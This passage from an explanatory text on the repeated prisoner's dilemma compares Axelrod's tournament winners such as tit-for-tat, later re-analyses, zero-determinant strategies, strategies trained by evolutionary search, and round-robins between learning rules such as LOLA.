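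Agents trained by different methods have done less well together in other games, including Shaper and M-FOS in Khan and colleagues' grid game. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap among agents that were still learning: DUOS agents cooperated with DUOS agents from other training runs but not with POLA agents. Those agents could adapt to each other between matches, but finished policies get no further training that could correct a bad start.

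## How trained strategies compare with tournament winners

A computer tournament tests how well strategies do with unfamiliar partners. Every program plays every other program, and usually the one with the highest total score wins. Tournaments made some strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma famous, although nobody trained them.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers, mostly game theory experts, to submit programs to a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the results as a "primer" on playing the game well.

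Fourteen programs entered, and Axelrod added one that chose its moves at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Each player scored 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0. Two programs that always cooperated would each get 600 points in a match, and two that always defected would each get 200.

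Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the 14 programs and won with an average of 504 points per match. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are never the first to defect. Each of these eight averaged at least 472 points, and none of the other programs averaged more than 401.

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports that tit-for-tat won again in a second tournament, whose 62 entrants could study the results of the first. This time the length of each match was random, so entrants couldn't plan for the last round.

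Axelrod gave four reasons for tit for tat's success. It is nice, so it doesn't start conflicts. It retaliates, which discourages the other player from defecting again. It forgives, so cooperation can resume. And it is clear enough for the other player to understand. He also advised players not to mind if the other player earned more, and not to be too clever.

### How much depended on the other entrants

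The score table from the first tournament shows how a few entrants could decide the winner. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprinted and re-analysed it. (Their lead author is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) These are the scores of four of the nice programs:

| Program | Average with the eight nice programs | With Graaskamp's program | With Downing's program | With the random program | Overall average |
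|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 599 | 597 | 597 | 441 | 504 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 599 | 310 | 601 | 573 | 500 |
| Nydegger | 599 | 433 | 158 | 464 | 486 |
| Friedman (grim trigger) | 599 | 307 | 207 | 598 | 473 |

The nice programs nearly always cooperated with one another, so their ranking depended on how they scored against the other programs. Grim trigger scored 157 points more than tit-for-tat against the random program, but 680 fewer against Graaskamp's and Downing's programs combined. Axelrod called these two "kingmakers". If we leave them out and average the remaining scores, tit-for-tat drops to eighth of 13 programs and Nydegger's program wins.

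Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format, dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sending each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final most often, in 42% of tournaments, but won only 11% of all tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and one by Stein and Anatol Rapoport won 25%.

The score differences in those finals were often small. Against the eight nice programs, Stein and Rapoport's program scored 4,794 points and tit-for-tat scored 4,790. The scores match what a program would get by cooperating until the last two rounds and then defecting. Against tit-for-tat, such a program gets 600 points and tit-for-tat gets 595. Axelrod's second tournament used random match lengths to prevent this tactic, so the tactic's success in the re-analysis is weak evidence about games with no known end.

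Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won. Tit-for-tat came last because it can never outscore its partner, and the program with the most wins was among the bottom five on points. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, those that won more matches tended to score fewer points (rank correlation −0.45).

The objection based on counting wins is weaker than the one about kingmakers. Always-defect never loses a match, so counting wins favours it even when it earns very little. Total score is the better measure if the payoffs represent what the players want, but the resulting ranking still depends on which strategies enter and can depend on the payoffs too. Rapoport and colleagues cite simulations by Kretz (2011) in which changing the payoffs changed the winning strategy.

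### Generosity and extortion in one field

In 2012, Stewart and Plotkin, in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, tested the newly discovered zero-determinant strategies, which fix a relation between the two players' long-run scores. According to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, a guide from the developers of an open-source tournament library, their field had 19 strategies. These are some of the results:

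| Strategy | Rank by average score | Rank by matches won |
|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 (generous zero-determinant) | 1 | 16 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2 | 18 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3 | Last, or close to it |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 7 | 13 |
| Random | 8 | 8 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 11 |
| Extort-2 | 18 | 2 |

The top three strategies all forgive some defections. ZDGTFT-2 always cooperates after its partner cooperates. After its partner defects, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it had cooperated and 1/4 if it had also defected.

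With Axelrod's payoffs, both zero-determinant strategies in the table relate their score to their partner's by a factor of 2. Extort-2 gains twice as much as its partner over the mutual-defection score of 1. ZDGTFT-2 falls twice as far as its partner below the mutual-cooperation score of 3, so if its partner averages 2.5, it averages 2. ZDGTFT-2 loses such matches, but its partner has a reason to return to full cooperation.

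Few strategies competed, and a random player finished above grim trigger, so the exact ranking may not hold with a different set of entrants. According to Axelrod-Python, the original article also doesn't fully define several strategies, which makes the tournament hard to repeat.

### Strategies trained against a fixed field

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, trained strategies to win tournaments. Their opponents came from the Axelrod-Python library, which collects strategies from decades of research. They call their method reinforcement learning, but it doesn't use payoff gradients or action values. For most strategies, they used an evolutionary search:

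1. Start with 40 candidate strategies of the same type.
2. Play each one many times against every training opponent and calculate its average score.
3. Keep the best ten.
4. Replace the others with new candidates made by combining and randomly changing strategies.
5. Repeat for 500 generations.

They instead used a particle swarm for one type of strategy, a table that gives the probability of cooperating after each recent pattern of moves. A particle swarm moves many candidates through the space of possible settings, pulling each towards the best settings that it and the others have found.

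The most successful trained strategy was a table of 64 fixed responses, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Others were small neural networks or finite state machines, which move between a few internal states depending on what the opponent does.

Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. The 11 strategies with the highest median scores were all trained. The best averaged 2.96 points per round, compared with 2.86 for the best of the designed strategies. Tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments.

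The trained strategies generally did not defect first, and they cooperated with other strong strategies. They retaliated quickly and exploited some of the weaker strategies. The best trained strategy won only about 48 of its 175 matches, while always-defect won about 162.

A trained strategy didn't need a long memory to beat the designed ones. One memory-one strategy came tenth, with these chances of cooperating:

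| Previous round | Trained memory-one strategy | Generous tit-for-tat with the same payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other player defected | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Only this player defected | 0 | 1 |
| Both defected | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The trained strategy forgives a partner's single defection more often than generous tit-for-tat does. But if it defects and its partner still cooperates, it defects again, so it fully exploits partners that don't retaliate.

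These scores probably overstate how well the trained strategies would do against unfamiliar opponents, because most of their opponents in the tournament came from the library they had trained against. However, most of the trained strategies had used an earlier version of the library, which lacked several of these opponents.

The training objective also matters. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, studied populations in which successful strategies replace others, and trained some strategies to take over such populations. Strategies trained for total score were the best invaders, while those best at resisting invasion used "handshakes", patterns of opening moves by which copies recognise each other.

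### What mistakes change

Mistakes are especially harmful to tit-for-tat. With Axelrod's payoffs, two tit-for-tat players who make occasional mistakes average 2.25 points per round instead of 3. According to Rapoport and colleagues, tit-for-tat also failed to win a 1991 tournament in which Jonathan Bendor and colleagues included mistakes.

Harper and colleagues repeated their tournament with a 5% chance that any move would be reversed. DBS, a designed strategy that models its opponent and allows for mistakes, won with an average of 2.57 points. Two strategies trained with mistakes came next, with 2.53 and 2.52. The 64-response table that had won without mistakes fell out of the top 15. Harper and colleagues suggest that two rounds of memory are too few to distinguish mistakes from deliberate tests, apologies and retaliation.

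Less forgiving strategies could also do well. Spiteful tit-for-tat, which defects forever once its opponent defects twice in a row, came ninth. Forgiving an accidental defection helps against a partner that otherwise cooperates, but forgiveness loses points against a partner whose strategy is to defect, and a large field contains many of both.

### What winning strategies have in common

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran about 45,600 tournaments so that their results would depend less on any one set of competitors. For each set, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random and ran four tournaments: a standard one, one with mistakes, one with random match lengths, and one with both. For their main results, they used only the tournaments where the chance of a mistake and the chance of the match ending after each round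 were both at most 10%.

Each of the four types of tournament had a different strategy with the best median rank. The most consistent was a 16-state machine that Harper and colleagues had trained with 5% mistakes. It came second in two types and fourth in the other two, which suggests that training with mistakes also prepares a strategy for other conditions.

Glynatsi and colleagues keep some of Axelrod's advice and revise the rest:

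- **Be nice** when there are no mistakes or when matches are long.
- **Retaliate and forgive** as conditions require, with more retaliation in short matches and more forgiveness when mistakes are common.
- **Be a little envious**, which in practice means exploiting weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones.
- **Be clever**, since complex strategies often did best.
- **Adapt to the field.** In most types of tournament, winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average entrant.

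Tit-for-tat's early success may be partly due to copying its partner's moves, which makes it cooperate about as often as the programs around it. Zero-determinant extorters do badly because they try to exploit every opponent and can't switch to mutual cooperation against strong ones.

The evidence on forgiveness is mixed, but it supports a limited amount. Winners often cooperated about half the time after a round in which only the other player defected, although in tournaments without mistakes some winners never did. But across all strategies, those that cooperated more often in this situation tended to rank lower in every type of tournament, including those with mistakes.

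These are also only correlations. How often a strategy cooperates depends partly on its opponents, so copying a winner's cooperation rate wouldn't necessarily make another strategy win.

### Fixed opponents and learning opponents

Training against a fixed field is easier than training against other learners. The opponents stay the same from one generation to the next, so a candidate's average score measures its progress, apart from luck. If the candidate learns to exploit a cooperative opponent, that opponent is just as cooperative in the next match, whereas a learning partner would become less cooperative, as happens when one of two gradient learners stops reciprocating.

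Harper and colleagues' tournament included four Q-learners. No strategy carried what it learned in one match into the next, so the Q-learners had only 200 rounds to learn about each opponent. None reached the top 15, whether or not the matches included mistakes.

The search can also jump between strategies, while a gradient learner takes small steps. In the running example, suppose 20% of an agent's partners are reciprocators with (p, q) = (0.95, 0.05) and the rest are defectors with (0.05, 0.05). The agent averages 0.10 per round with the reciprocators' strategy and 0.07 with the defectors'. A designer would choose reciprocity, and a search that tried both would keep it. But a gradient learner that starts as a defector would cooperate even less, because a small increase in p or q lowers its payoff.

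A defector gets a higher payoff by switching to the reciprocators' strategy once reciprocators make up 11% of its partners, but it gains from a small increase in p only once they make up 40%. Between these two levels, reciprocity would beat defection in a tournament, but a defector learning by gradient updates would move away from reciprocity.

A fixed field also keeps testing how a strategy responds to defection, because some opponents always defect. Two agents that train only with each other can stop getting this practice.

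### Tournaments between learners

In the round-robin by Foerster and colleagues, the entrants were learning rules instead of finished strategies. LOLA, their opponent-shaping rule, played with exact gradients against four older methods:

- **A naive Q-learner** learns the value of each of its own actions.
- **A joint-action learner** learns the value of each combination of both players' actions.
- **Policy hill-climbing** gradually shifts an agent's probabilities towards the action with the highest estimated value.
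- **"Win or Learn Fast"** does the same, but learns faster when it is losing than when it is winning.

Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it finished near the middle in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

This tournament measures how well a rule does while its opponents are still changing, which a tournament of finished programs can't measure. But the result depends on which methods are entered, as Axelrod's did. None of LOLA's four rivals is designed to influence what its opponent learns. In Lee and colleagues' later tournament, which included several other methods for shaping an opponent's learning, LOLA came second to DUOS.

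In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments with language models. In such tournaments, successful strategies become more common over time. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so a tournament between prompted models tests the tendencies they already have.

### Where the findings agree and differ

The methods answer different questions, so their winners aren't directly comparable.

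| Method | What it optimises | Opponents | Typical result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a tournament entry | The designer's guess at what will score well | Other finished programs | Tit-for-tat or a more generous version | Which entry earns most in that field |
| Searching against a fixed field | Average score over the whole field | More than 170 programs | A nice strategy that retaliates and exploits weak opponents | How much a strategy can earn in that field |
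| Two naive gradient learners | A small gain against the current partner | One other learner | Usually mutual defection | Where learning leads from a given start |
| A population of gradient learners | A small gain against current partners | Many other learners | Always-defect or generous tit-for-tat | How the mix of learners affects the outcome |
| A round-robin of learning rules | Whatever each rule optimises | Other rules that are still learning | LOLA earned most against four older rules | Which of those rules earns most while learning |

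The clearest agreement between the training and tournament results is that reciprocity works best with some forgiveness. The three highest-scoring strategies in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament all forgave some defections. Wolfe and Plotkin's population with unequal learning rates also approached generous tit-for-tat, although no learner was trained to win a tournament.

The right amount of forgiveness is harder to compare. In the donation game, defecting always saves the same cost, c. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so no single cost-to-benefit ratio c/b applies.

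The findings differ more on exploitation. Exploiting unconditional cooperators raises a strategy's score against a fixed set of opponents and does not hurt it later, but it can undo cooperation between gradient learners.

A strategy that value learners settle on can also do poorly in a tournament. Q-learners often settle on win-stay, lose-shift and can also settle on grim trigger, but these strategies came seventh and tenth, respectively, in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament. Learners can settle on them because each is a good reply to a copy of itself, but a tournament also includes opponents that exploit or provoke them.

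Conversely, learners may never reach a strategy that wins tournaments. In the running example, most pairs of identical gradient learners end in mutual defection, even if generous tit-for-tat would score well in a tournament. Learners that start with a tournament winner may also abandon it, as patient Q-learners do when they switch from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate.
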